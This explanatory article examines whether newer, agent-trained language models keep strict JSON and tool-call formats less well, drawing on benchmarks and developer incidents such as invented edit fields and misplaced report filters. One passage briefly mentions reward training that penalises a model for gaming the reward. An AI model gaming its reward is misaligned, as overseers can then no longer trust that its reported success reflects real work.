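# Does training AI models to be helpful agents make them worse at keeping strict output formats?

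## What is an output contract, and what does post-training do?

An output contract is an exact specification of a language model's output that other software relies on. An introductory sentence that would be harmless in a chat window can make a program fail when the text goes straight into that program. The contract may be a detailed list of permitted fields, a set of extraction rules, or only the instruction "return only the JSON" (JSON is a common plain-text format for structured data).

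Some developers report that newer models keep such contracts less well than the models they replace, contrary to what developers tend to expect. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) described newer versions of Anthropic's Claude models that worked out file edits correctly but added invented fields to the edit request, so the receiving software rejected it. The older Claude models did not do this. Ronacher suspected post-training, which is all the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. Whether Ronacher is right depends partly on what counts as breaking a contract.

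### One email and four layers

Take a company that sorts its support mail with a model. This email arrives:

> Hello, you charged my card twice this month. Please refund one of the payments. Dana Ortiz

The company's software needs a JSON object with three fields and no other text. The field `category` must hold `billing`, `shipping`, `technical` or `other`. The field `order_number` holds the order number exactly as the customer wrote it, or `null` if the email gives none. The field `summary` holds one sentence. A correct output is:

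```json
{"category": "billing", "order_number": null, "summary": "Customer reports a double charge and wants one refund."}
```

The developer can write down most of this in JSON Schema, a standard language for stating which fields, types and values a JSON document may contain:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "category": {"type": "string", "enum": ["billing", "shipping", "technical", "other"]},
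    "order_number": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "summary": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["category", "order_number", "summary"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The last setting, `false`, makes any field that the schema does not list an error. JSON Schema permits such fields by default. OpenAI's *Function calling* requires this setting in strict mode, which guarantees that the output fits the schema. Strict mode also makes every field compulsory, so developers represent an optional value by allowing it to be `null`, as with the order number here.

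An output can break this contract at four layers.

| Layer | Demand | An output that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The text parses as JSON | `{"category": "billing", "order_number": null, "summary": "Double charge."` |
| Schema | Right fields, types and permitted values | `{"category": "payments", "order_number": null, "summary": "Double charge."}` |
| Content rules | Right values, and `null` when the source is silent | `{"category": "billing", "order_number": "2291", "summary": "Double charge."}` |
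| Exclusivity | Nothing added before, after or inside | `Here is the ticket: {"category": "billing", "order_number": null, "summary": "Double charge."}` |

The syntax failure lacks a closing brace, and TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax* says a conforming processor should not accept malformed text. The schema failure parses, and "Payments" is a sensible label, but the company has no queue of that name. The invented order number is the most dangerous of the four, because it passes both the parser and the schema and may send a clerk to another customer's order. Software that enforces a schema does not prevent this. *Tool Calling*, part of the documentation for vLLM, a program for running models, promises a call that parses, "not a high-quality one".

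Exclusivity failures usually show up as errors at another layer. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, defines a JSON text as a single value with only whitespace around it. A strict parser that applies this grammar to the whole output will therefore report a syntax error at "Here is the ticket", even though the object that follows is correct. An extra field inside the object, such as `"priority": "high"`, causes a schema error, or passes unnoticed if the schema permits additions. Exclusivity still deserves its own layer because the model has done the task and then added to it, which needs a different remedy from an inability to write JSON. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, for example, the text to replace and its replacement were correct to the byte, but the model had added a made-up field such as `requireUnique` after them.

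### Tool calls are text

The same task can take the form of a tool call. The developer declares a function, perhaps `file_ticket`, with the three fields as its parameters. This declaration of name, parameters and types is the tool schema. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a contract between the application and the model, and stresses that the model only writes a request, which other software acts on.

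Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide from the company that hosts many open models, follows one call from start to finish. The developer supplies two functions, one for the temperature and one for the wind speed at a location. A library converts their names, argument types and descriptions into JSON Schema and places the result in the prompt, together with a user's question about the temperature in Paris. The model then generates an opening tag, a line of JSON and a closing tag. The line of JSON reads:

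```json
{"arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}, "name": "get_current_temperature"}
```

The function has not run yet. The harness, meaning the software around the model, extracts the JSON from between the tags, calls the function with those arguments and receives the value 22. It then adds the request and the result to the conversation and runs the model again. This time the model writes an ordinary sentence giving the temperature. An agent repeats this loop for as long as the task requires.

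The extraction step can be simple text matching. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's interface builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions and parses the model's output with regular expressions, which are text-search patterns. Hugging Face's *Response Parsing* prints the patterns for gpt-oss, a family of open models from OpenAI. One pattern picks out the function's name, and another takes the text after a marker and passes it to a JSON parser. A harness usually then compares the arguments with the tool schema and returns an error if they do not fit, so that the model can try again.

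The tags and key names are learned conventions that differ between models. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly outside the response format it was trained on. Training datasets also differ in how they write calls. *ACLArena (2026)*, a study of multi-stage agent training, found some that use code snippets and others that use improvised JSON or special markup, and converted them all to one template. Unless the software uses constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema, a well-formed call is very likely but not guaranteed.

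Some behaviour is also harmless in tool-call formats but breaks a bare contract. Anthropic notes that Claude often comments on what it is about to do before it calls a tool. This causes no problem because the interface delivers the comment and the call in separate blocks. In the email task, the same comment before the object breaks exclusivity.

### What each stage of training rewards

A base model is a model that has only been trained to predict text. Barolo (2026) points out in *From Tokens to Agents* that it treats an instruction as text to continue. Given Dana's email and a request for JSON, it might produce another email. Post-training changes this in stages, usually in the order below.

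Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which describes the training of a research agent, gives the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\sum_t m_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives it after the tokens before it. The factor $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's responses and 0 for instructions and tool results. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on each token of the demonstration, whether or not the response is any good. For output contracts this literalness helps. If the demonstration opens with a brace, any probability left on "Here is" raises the loss. Barolo accordingly credits SFT with teaching task formats and structured outputs. It teaches the formats in its examples, however, and developers often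 narrow these: the team behind *ZGCM-1* (2026), a model for mathematics and web search, converted all its examples to a common tool schema before training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces imitation with a score. People compare responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then trains to produce responses that score well. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the objective as

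$$U(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{c}\, r(x,y) - D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\right]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $c$ sets the weight of the reward. The term $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, typically the SFT model, and discourages large departures from it. In RLHF, the reward is a predicted preference for the response as a whole, so bare JSON scores high only to the extent that the people comparing responses preferred it.

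Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the optimisation step but replaces the reward model with a verifier, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives unit tests and exact-match checks as typical verifiers. A program could easily check the email task for syntax, schema and exclusivity, but the developer decides whether it does, and a check on the answer alone puts no constraint on how the answer is presented. For example, in one of Clay and colleagues' test tasks, the model earned its reward if a target sentence appeared anywhere in the output, and the researchers added a length penalty to discourage rambling. If a verifier checked only that the object was present, "Here is the ticket" followed by the object would score as well as the object alone.

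Agentic reinforcement learning trains the model on tasks that take many steps and involve tools, and rewards the outcome. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a design for command-line agents in which the model works in several harnesses. The model sees the instructions, the tools and the results of its actions, but the reference solutions and some of the checks are hidden. It is rewarded for verified completion of the task and penalized for violating constraints, wasting computation and gaming the reward. Language models can also do the grading. *Marco DeepResearch* uses one to grade outcomes and a second for the uncertain cases. Where the reward depends only on the outcome, a malformed tool call matters only if the harness rejects it, because the model then loses a step and may fail the task.

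In practice the stages overlap. *PivotRL* (2026) reports that Nemotron-3-Super's post-training ran agentic environments alongside others for reasoning and chat. So when a new model breaks a format, outsiders cannot use its release date or the word "agentic" in its announcement to tell which kind of training is responsible.

### What "erode" can mean

The claim that post-training makes a model worse at following formats can mean that the model has lost the ability, that it still has the ability but its default behavior has changed, or that it tends to use a different format it was trained on. These problems need different remedies, and a single failed output could result from any of them.

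The most serious case is a lost ability, which could result from catastrophic forgetting, the overwriting of earlier learning by new training. Clay and colleagues deliberately created something close to this. They trained models away from a target sentence until its probability was almost zero, then applied reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward. The models never recovered the sentence, because they never produced it and so never earned a reward. An unmodified model that started with a probability of about 3.5 percent did learn it, after 40 steps without progress, while a smaller one at about 0.5 percent failed. The target was a film quotation, so these thresholds do not carry over to JSON. The results do suggest that the loss of an ability is a matter of degree, and that the way to test for it is to sample many outputs under clear instructions and with worked examples. If the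 right format hardly ever appears, the ability is lost for practical purposes.

When only a model's default format has changed, a plain instruction can restore the right one. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, tested this on a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewriting a set of tools into equivalent schemas and keeping the tasks identical. The model succeeded on 77 percent of tasks with the original tools, but on only 7 percent when it had to look up each tool's argument names before calling it. Adding one sentence that described the convention raised that to 52 percent. For a schema that spread each action over several calls to open, fill in and commit a transaction, a similar sentence raised success only from 28 to 34 percent. One sentence can therefore fix much of what looks like inability, but the experiment did not compare a model before and after agent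 training, so it does not show what caused the failures.

An instruction may also overcome a pull toward a trained format, so a model's recovery when instructed does not show whether it had such a pull or a changed default. The errors are more informative, because a model whose default has become chatty will add chat around many different formats, whereas a mismatched model's errors will resemble one particular other format. Anthropic's documentation supports the idea that such pulls exist. It describes the schemas Anthropic publishes for common tools as "trained-in" and states that Claude calls them more reliably than a custom tool that does the same job. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how a mismatch can make a call fail. Its simulated household accepts the command to move to a drawer in a different form under each of three schemas, and returns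 "Invalid tool format" for a call in the wrong form, even though the intended operation is the same.

Two kinds of test can isolate the mismatch. Liu and colleagues reran their tasks and executed each malformed call as the action it evidently stood for. The rise in success measures how many failures were due to format alone. It was largest when all the tools had been merged into one, because the Qwen3 models and the smaller Qwen2.5 models kept calling the original tool names. The second kind of test changes one detail of the format and keeps the task the same. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) changes the required key from `args` to `arguments`. If a model succeeds more often with one of these equivalent keys, and that key matches its training data, a mismatch is the natural explanation.

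In the email task, an upgraded model might begin every answer with "Here is the ticket". If telling it to start and end with a brace fixes this, the default has changed. The model might instead keep writing `issue_type` where the schema has `category`. If renaming the field in the schema fixes that, it points to a mismatch. If neither change helps, and worked examples don't help over a hundred attempts, the most likely explanation is a lost ability.

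Before running any of this, the developer should confirm that the prompt template, the fixed text that wraps each request, suits the new model. In a post titled *remove "commentary" from the valid channel list*, a gpt-oss user traced failures on nearly every task without tools to a default template that offered the model an output channel meant for tool calls. Correcting the template greatly improved accuracy without retraining.

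## How is compliance with a format measured, and how well do models do?

Researchers use two kinds of benchmark to measure format compliance. Instruction-following tests add checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, to ordinary requests, and a short program checks whether the answer meets them. Structured-output tests give the model a document and a schema, then compare its JSON with a correct answer field by field. Instruction-following scores have mostly risen as models' agentic scores have risen. Structured-output results are mixed, and in three model families the newer model produced valid JSON less often than the older one on the largest set of tasks.

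### Checking constraints by program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced IFEval, which became the most popular test of this kind. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions drawn from 25 types. Typical instructions set a maximum number of words or require the answer to end with an exact phrase. The type closest to an output contract, "Entire output should be wrapped in JSON format", doesn't require any particular fields.

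IFEval has a strict and a loose score. The strict score is based on the answer exactly as the model wrote it. The loose score checks eight versions of the answer, covering every combination of keeping or removing the first line, the last line and the Markdown emphasis, and the answer passes if any version does. Zhou and colleagues added it so that a stray pair of asterisks or an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" would not count as a failure. A correct JSON object below the line "Here is the ticket:" would therefore pass the loose check, although it breaks exclusivity.

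The difference between the two scores is a rough upper limit on how often such additions were the only fault. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9 percent of prompts on the strict score and 79.3 percent on the loose one. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 43.1 and 47.0 percent. Most failures in 2023 therefore came from not doing what the instruction required, rather than from extra text around a compliant answer.

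By 2025 IFEval had become too easy to be informative. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that models with only two billion parameters were scoring above 80 percent, and argued that developers had overfitted their models to IFEval's 25 types of constraint. The team behind Nemotron-4 340B, for example, had generated training examples from IFEval's list of constraints.

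IFBench, a replacement for IFEval, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints. The requests come from real chatbot conversations held back from release, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. One constraint requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. The set-up mostly matches IFEval's, but scores were far lower. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50 percent.

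IFBench scores are only indirect evidence of how well models keep strict output formats. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some of the constraints may seem contrived, and a model that writes the wrong number of questions might still fill in a schema perfectly. The checking program also doesn't measure the quality of the answer. In the researchers' training experiments, models that learned to satisfy the constraints sometimes neglected the request itself.

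### Checking the JSON itself

Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, tested models on a job much like sorting support mail. They used GPT-4o to generate JSON records and write an email around each, then checked the results by hand. This left 995 emails of five kinds, including IT support tickets and sick-leave requests. They ran 22 open models, with GPT-4o for reference, and tried five ways of requesting the JSON.

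The best models, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.96 out of 1 on individual fields but only 0.52 on whole documents. The field score gives partial credit for near misses, but a document counts as correct only if every value is right. In the standard prompt-only setting, GPT-4o returned a flawed object for 473 of the 995 emails. It never omitted a required key, and 96 percent of the flawed objects contained a wrong value.

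LLMStructBench is more lenient than a real contract in two ways. When a model surrounded its JSON with other text, the researchers extracted the object with a search pattern and recorded the case separately. The emails also contain every value the schema requires, so the benchmark never tests a case like the missing order number in Dana's email.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, April 2026) covers more kinds of source. It was designed to measure whether the values in the output are correct, which tests of schema compliance such as JSONSchemaBench do not. It gave 21 models a question, a schema and a source text. There were 5,000 text records built from Wikipedia passages, 209 records from scanned documents and 115 from recorded meetings. The models received the scans and recordings as accurate transcripts, so that errors in reading images or recognizing speech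 could not lower the scores.

The benchmark reports seven metrics, and two of them matter most here. The JSON pass rate is the share of outputs that parse and fit the schema. Value accuracy is the share of individual values that exactly match the correct answer:

$$\text{Value accuracy} = \frac{|\{p \in G : \mathcal{G}[p] = \mathcal{P}[p]\}|}{|G|}$$

Here $G$ is the set of positions in the correct object that hold a value, $\mathcal{G}[p]$ is the correct value at position $p$, and $\mathcal{P}[p]$ is the model's value there. An output that fails the schema scores zero on every value. The other metrics give partial credit for similar wording, measure how much of the structure is present, check data types, and count fully correct objects.

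| Source | Best value accuracy | JSON pass rate of the same model | Most objects correct in full, any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 97.2% | 52.6% |
| Scanned documents | 67.2% (Gemma 4 31B) | 99.5% | 13.0% |
| Meetings | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 86.0% | 0.9% |

On text, nearly every model produced valid JSON. The median pass rate was 97.5 percent, and only three of the 21 models fell below 95 percent. The weakest, GPT-OSS-20B, returned output that did not parse in 659 of 5,000 cases. But depending on the model, 17 to 31 percent of the values were wrong or missing. In one meeting record, the target market was people aged "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to 35" in an object that fitted the schema.

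The score for meetings is very low partly because answers must match the key exactly. An answer of "United States" earns nothing if the key has "American", and a correct list in the wrong order loses credit for every misplaced item. But the leading model on meetings reached only 46.4 percent on the metric that gives credit for partial matches in wording, so exact matching does not explain most of the shortfall. It is harder to extract information from long conversations with several speakers than from two Wikipedia paragraphs.

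*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results, even for validity. It gave six models 35 PDF documents with schemas of 12 to 369 fields. Human annotators had spent 68 hours preparing the 12,867 correct values. Each field has its own standard of correctness. For example, an identifier must match exactly, while an amount may differ by a small margin and a company name may appear in an equivalent form. The scoring also distinguishes fields that the model left out from fields that it filled with values not in the source, such as an invented order number.

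Only 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid JSON, and 4.6 percent of fields passed. The field pass rate was low largely because company financial reports, which have a 369-field schema, supply 84 percent of the field checks, and no model produced a valid output for any of them. Without those reports, the pass rate was 28 percent. Among valid outputs it was 73 percent, although these tended to come from easier cases.

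The 103 failures also had different causes:

- In 41 cases the model returned nothing usable, which happened only with the GPT models and Gemini 3 Pro.
- In 31 cases a Claude or Gemini model left a comma before a closing brace, which JavaScript permits and JSON does not.
- In 20 cases the document exceeded Anthropic's 100-page limit, so the Claude models never had a chance to answer.
- The remaining 11 outputs or inputs exceeded a length limit.

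Output length explains much of the difference between this benchmark and the previous one. Singh and colleagues capped outputs at 2,048 tokens, while a correct financial report in ExtractBench takes about 24,400. Credit agreements average 137 pages but need only about 900 tokens of output, and they had the highest pass rate of the five document types. Nesting mattered less. Sports results have the deepest schema, yet 90 percent of those outputs were valid. Models generally produce valid JSON for short objects, but the models of early 2026 often failed to do so for very long ones.

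Ferguson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the providers' schema-enforcing modes. The number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77, mostly because the providers rejected the résumé schema.

### Newer models against older ones

Developers do not disclose how much agentic training each model received, so the best available substitute is to compare models' compliance scores with their agentic scores. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published both for its 27-billion-parameter models in August 2026. It also published both for its largest models and several competitors. The table shows scores on IFBench and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multi-step command-line work.

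| Model, older to newer within each family | IFBench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.8 | 86.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.5 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.2 | 84.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.5 | 84.6 |

Agentic and IFBench scores rose together in the Qwen families, while in the Claude family the agentic score rose and the IFBench score barely changed. Neither pattern looks like a decline in format compliance. IFBench scores have also risen over the longer term. The leading models of early 2025 scored below 50 percent, and Grok 4.3 now leads the *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard with 83.3 percent, based on tests that Artificial Analysis runs itself.

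One generation does seem to have done worse than the one before it. LLM Stats' *IFBench*, a page that collects scores, lists Qwen3.5-27B at 76.5 percent, seven points above its successor, Qwen3.6-27B. But the two figures may come from different test settings, and the Qwen pages do not specify whether they use strict or loose scoring. Under loose scoring, a model could start adding an introductory line to every answer without lowering its score.

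The Structured Output Benchmark allows a more direct comparison because Singh and colleagues ran every model with the same prompts and schemas. These are the JSON pass rates, in percent, for the four families in which they tested both an older and a newer model of a similar class.

| Family | Text | Scanned documents | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 → GPT-5.4 | 97.4 → 98.8 → 99.9 | 86.7 → 93.2 → 92.0 | 93.0 → 91.3 → 86.9 |
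| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 98.3 → 95.1 | 78.6 → 76.4 | 86.0 → 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 97.5 → 94.5 | 88.0 → 99.5 | 88.6 → 77.3 |
| Qwen3-30B → Qwen3.5-35B | 98.8 → 97.4 | 88.4 → 85.4 | 99.1 → 96.5 |

GPT models became almost perfect on text. Both Google families got worse on text by about three percentage points, or roughly 150 more rejected outputs in 5,000, and the Qwen models got worse by 1.4 points, or about 70 outputs. These differences are too large to be due to chance. On meetings, all four families declined, but with 115 records each decline amounts to only 3 to 13 outputs, so none is conclusive alone.

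These declines are the best evidence in the benchmarks for the developers' complaints, but they do not identify a cause. Singh and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it, which could have handicapped a newer model that its developer had tuned to reason before answering. The cap on output length could also have cut off a model that writes longer values. In one pair of models in ExtractBench, the newer one did better. GPT-5 produced valid JSON for 13 of 35 documents, and GPT-5.2 for 21.

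### Small error rates in long runs

A change of two or three points matters more to an agent than to a program that makes one call. Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls in a run, and each call has a 99.5 percent chance of fitting its schema, whatever happened in the others. The chance that all 40 fit is

$$0.995^{40} \approx 0.82$$

so 18 percent of runs contain at least one malformed call, although only one call in 200 is malformed. To keep 99 percent of 40-call runs free of errors, the model would need to get about 99.975 percent of individual calls right. The same arithmetic shows what the Gemini decline on text would mean if it carried over to tool calls. At 98.3 percent per call, half of all 40-call runs would be free of errors. At 95.1 percent, only 13 percent would be.

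Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model may get one particular tool wrong almost every time, so that runs fail only when they depend on that tool. Retrying also helps less when errors are not independent. If a second attempt had an independent 99.5 percent chance of success, 99.9 percent of 40-call runs would succeed with at most one retry per call. But a model that consistently adds an invented field will probably add it again unless the error message identifies what to remove.

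### Limits of the evidence

All of these benchmarks compare finished products rather than testing one model before and after agentic training. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, Google may have changed the architecture, the data and every stage of post-training, and any of these could have lowered the pass rate. A higher score doesn't rule out harm from agentic training either, because a developer could also train the model on constraints like those in IFBench and raise its score by more than agentic training lowers it.

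The test prompts also differ from the conditions agents work in. IFEval prompts are single messages, IFBench conversations have at most three turns, and the structured-output tests each make one request and score one reply. ExtractBench includes long documents but no history of earlier tool calls. In an agent session, the instruction to return only JSON may be followed by dozens of tool results in other formats. A model could do well on all of these tests and still fail to follow that instruction in a long session.

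What a score shows also depends on which constraints were tested. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) notes that earlier instruction-following tests did not focus on instructions that conflict with conventions a model learned in training. "Return only the JSON" is such an instruction for a model that has learned to introduce its answers politely. A high score for avoiding commas is weak evidence that the model will follow it.

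An average can also hide a failure on one unusual format. *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (Masciari, Orlando and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on writing the same kinds of data in JSON, XML, YAML and TOON. TOON is a new, compact format that the models did not know, so the prompt explained it. The outputs parsed 99 percent of the time in JSON but 63 percent in TOON. The average over all four formats would be about 90 percent.

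Averaging over models hides just as much. On a combined score for structure, from 0 to 1, Llama 3.3 70B did about as well in TOON (0.82) as in JSON (0.81), while Gemma 3 4B scored 0.78 in JSON but only 0.05 in TOON. These scores compare formats, not model versions, but an upgrade that made a model worse in only one format would be equally hard to see in an average. To detect it, a developer has to run the old and new models on the schema the software uses.

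## What broke when deployers upgraded their models?

In the best-documented failures, the new model produced the right content but in a form that the receiving software could not use. Newer Claude models added invented fields to file edits, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 put a report's filters in a field meant for a description. Neither case looks like a lost ability, and neither shows that agentic training was responsible, because an upgrade changes many things besides training. In one comparison from July 2026, the newer model followed an instruction that the older one ignored.

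### Extra fields in a correct edit

Pi is a harness for coding agents. Its edit tool can make several replacements in a file with one call, so the arguments hold a path and a list named `edits`. Each entry in the list should have two fields, the old text and the new text. Ronacher found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added a third, as in this example:

```json
{
  "path": "billing.py",
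  "edits": [
    {"oldText": "fee = 3", "newText": "fee = 4", "requireUnique": true}
  ]
}
```

Pi has no `requireUnique` field, so it rejects the call and prompts the model to try again. The invented field names changed from one attempt to the next. Ronacher listed 16 of them, including `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost` and `oldText2`.

Older Claude models did not do this, and neither did the OpenAI Codex models Ronacher tested, which were all but the newest, 5.6. Ronacher also left out Claude Fable, suspecting that Anthropic's safety classifiers might silently pass its requests to Opus.

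The failure depended heavily on what came before the edit. It appeared in agent sessions in which the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then composed an edit several lines long, and only in some of those. Ronacher could not reproduce it at all until another user, Petr Baudis, supplied transcripts. These are the approximate results for Opus 4.8:

| What the model received | Share of attempts that failed |
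|---|---|
| A fresh request to edit a file | None |
| Baudis's session, continued | 20% |
| The same session with the model's past reasoning removed | 10% |
| The same session in strict mode | None |

A model that writes the call correctly four times out of five still has the ability to write it. The first row also shows why a benchmark of single requests could miss the problem.

The percentages are rough, and Ronacher does not give the number of trials. This matters most for the older models, because a model that failed 5 percent of the time would have about a 36 percent chance of completing 20 trials without an error ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). So the older models may have the same fault at a much lower rate.

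### A hypothesis about Claude Code

Ronacher favors the explanation that Anthropic trained the newer models in its own coding agent, Claude Code, or in something very similar. Claude Code's edit tool has a flatter format than Pi's. It takes a file path, an old string, a new string and an optional setting, `replace_all`. On this account, Opus 4.8 has learned that an edit may include one more optional field. Pi's format has no such field, so the model has no trained name for it and makes up a plausible one each time.

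Claude Code also tolerates malformed tool calls. Ronacher examined its compressed code and found that it accepts several names for the same parameter, converts values of the wrong type, repairs broken Unicode and silently drops fields it does not recognize. If Anthropic's training environment does the same, a call with a stray field still completes the task and earns the reward, so training would do little to discourage models from adding such fields.

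The position of the error fits this account. Claude appears to write a simple argument as plain text but a list of objects as JSON, so in Pi the replacement text becomes one long string full of escape characters. When the string ends, the model must write either a closing brace or a comma, and after a comma it has to add another field. Ronacher identifies this as the point where the model is least certain what comes next. But the older Claude models wrote the brace here, so the difficulty of this point cannot explain the change by itself, and the models must also differ in some way.

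Two observations fit the hypothesis less well. If the invented settings were attempts at `replace_all`, they should resemble it. `unique`, `requireUnique` and `forceMatchCount` all seem to concern how many matches an edit applies to, but `cost` and `children` are unrelated to it, and `replace_all` itself is not on Ronacher's list.

The Codex models are the other difficulty, because they handled Pi's tool without this fault even though it should be less familiar to them than to Claude. Willison (2026), commenting on Ronacher's post, noted that OpenAI trains its models on a different editing mechanism, `apply_patch`, whereas Claude's tool searches for text and replaces it. Evidently, unfamiliarity alone does not cause the fault. A format that closely resembles the trained one may confuse a model more than a very different one, or the tolerance of the training harness may matter more than the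 shape of its tools.

Anthropic does not publish its training environments, so the hypothesis about them remains a guess. A developer could easily test part of it by giving Pi a flat edit tool with Claude Code's field names and continuing Baudis's session. If the extra fields disappeared, that would suggest the problem came from a mismatch between Pi's tool format and the one used in training. It would not show that forgiveness during training caused the problem. Testing that would require comparing models trained in strict and forgiving harnesses.

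Ronacher also recalled that Opus 4.5 adapted exceptionally well to unfamiliar edit tools when it came out. If that impression is right, the change happened within a few versions of the same model family.

### Filters in the wrong field

In Pi, a malformed call has to be retried. The consequences were worse for a company whose reporting system moved from Claude Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5, because much of the faulty output went through. The system's team described the failure in a VentureBeat article, *When Claude changed, everything changed*, which The Executive Brief summarizes in *Sonnet 4.5 broke a JSON contract in production*.

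The system turned plain-English requests into calls to the company's data services, and by mid-2025 it was producing several hundred reports a month. When an analyst asked, for example, for sales in the Northeast from January to March by city, the model returned a JSON object with a `description`, an `api_call` naming the service to use, and a `post_body` with the filters. The team had already upgraded from Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7 and then to 4.0 without trouble.

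With Sonnet 4.5, a "meaningful percentage" of the outputs had the filters in the description and nothing in `post_body`. An output of this kind might look like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Sales by city. Body: {\"region\": \"Northeast\", \"from\": \"2026-01\", \"to\": \"2026-03\"}",
  "api_call": "sales_report",
  "post_body": {}
}
```

The output contains everything the analyst asked for, but the software read filters only from `post_body`. Some services returned an error. Others returned sales for all dates or all regions, which is more dangerous because the report looks normal and the reader may not notice that the filters weren't applied.

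Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes replied with a clarifying question, which a person in a chat could have answered. The reporting system could not pass the question to the analyst or hold the unfinished request while it waited for an answer.

The team concluded that the prompt had always been under-specified. It explained what each field was for but did not say that the description had to be in ordinary language and exclude material from the other fields. The earlier models had followed this rule without being given it. The team thought Sonnet 4.5 was trying to be more useful to a human reader, which would make this a change in default behavior. In the email example's terms, the object could pass a syntax check and a basic schema check and still break a content rule.

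That verdict explains the filters in the description better than it explains the empty `post_body`. The prompt said what `post_body` was for, and a model that followed it closely would have filled the field in, whatever else it wrote in the description, so the missing rule is probably only part of the explanation.

Serious Insights' *LLM Model Update Risk Management*, a commentary on the VentureBeat article, suggests that a model that follows instructions better may expose an ambiguity its predecessor ignored. This could apply to the clarifying questions. If a request really was ambiguous, the older model must have been guessing, and some of its guesses may have been wrong without anyone noticing.

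The team went back to Sonnet 4.0, but this was harder than expected. Around the time of the upgrade, the team had added connections to new data services and approved them only with Sonnet 4.5, so it had to retest each one with the older model under time pressure. Its longer-term answer was a large set of automatic tests that every new model must pass. One would check that the description contains no braces, web addresses or `curl` commands, which send web requests. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude 4.5 folded post_body into description, breaking JSON contracts and reports*, nobody had written such a test earlier because nobody had imagined that the model would put a command there.

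Going back to an older model also helps only temporarily, because providers retire old versions. Digital Matters' *Claude Sonnet 5.5 Ships With Breaking API Changes* (2026) gave November 30, 2026 as the retirement date for Sonnet 4.5, so teams still using it had to move to a newer model by then.

The incident is limited evidence about models in general because it comes from one company and has no published failure rate. It still shows that a change of default can do serious damage even when the model has all the right information.

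### GPT-4 in 2023

Such complaints predate coding agents such as Claude Code. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one task, the models wrote short programs, and an answer counted as directly executable if the whole output ran unedited and passed the tests. GPT-4's share of such answers fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June.

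The June version had started putting code between triple backticks, the Markdown notation that makes a chat window display text as code. Software that sends the whole output to an interpreter gets a syntax error. Chen and colleagues found that the code itself, without the backticks, was correct more often than before.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that an early version of the study, which had not yet checked whether the code was correct, had counted an attempt to be helpful as a failure. More broadly, they distinguished capability from behavior. A model gets most of its capabilities from its long initial training, which developers do not repeat, while fine-tuning is cheap and frequent and strongly affects which capabilities the model displays. The study was therefore consistent with a change in behavior but gave no evidence of lost capability.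 In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same abilities out of the model.

For the code test, this reading holds up well. Software that removed the backticks would have had better programs in June than in March.

The study's best-known result, on prime numbers, is less clear-cut. The early version tested GPT-4 only on primes, so Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 non-primes. They concluded that the models were mostly guessing, because the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June one nearly always answered "not prime". Chen and colleagues now report a balanced test with 500 numbers of each kind, in which GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84 to 51 percent. The results may disagree because Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas the balanced test included even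 numbers and others that are easy to rule out as primes.

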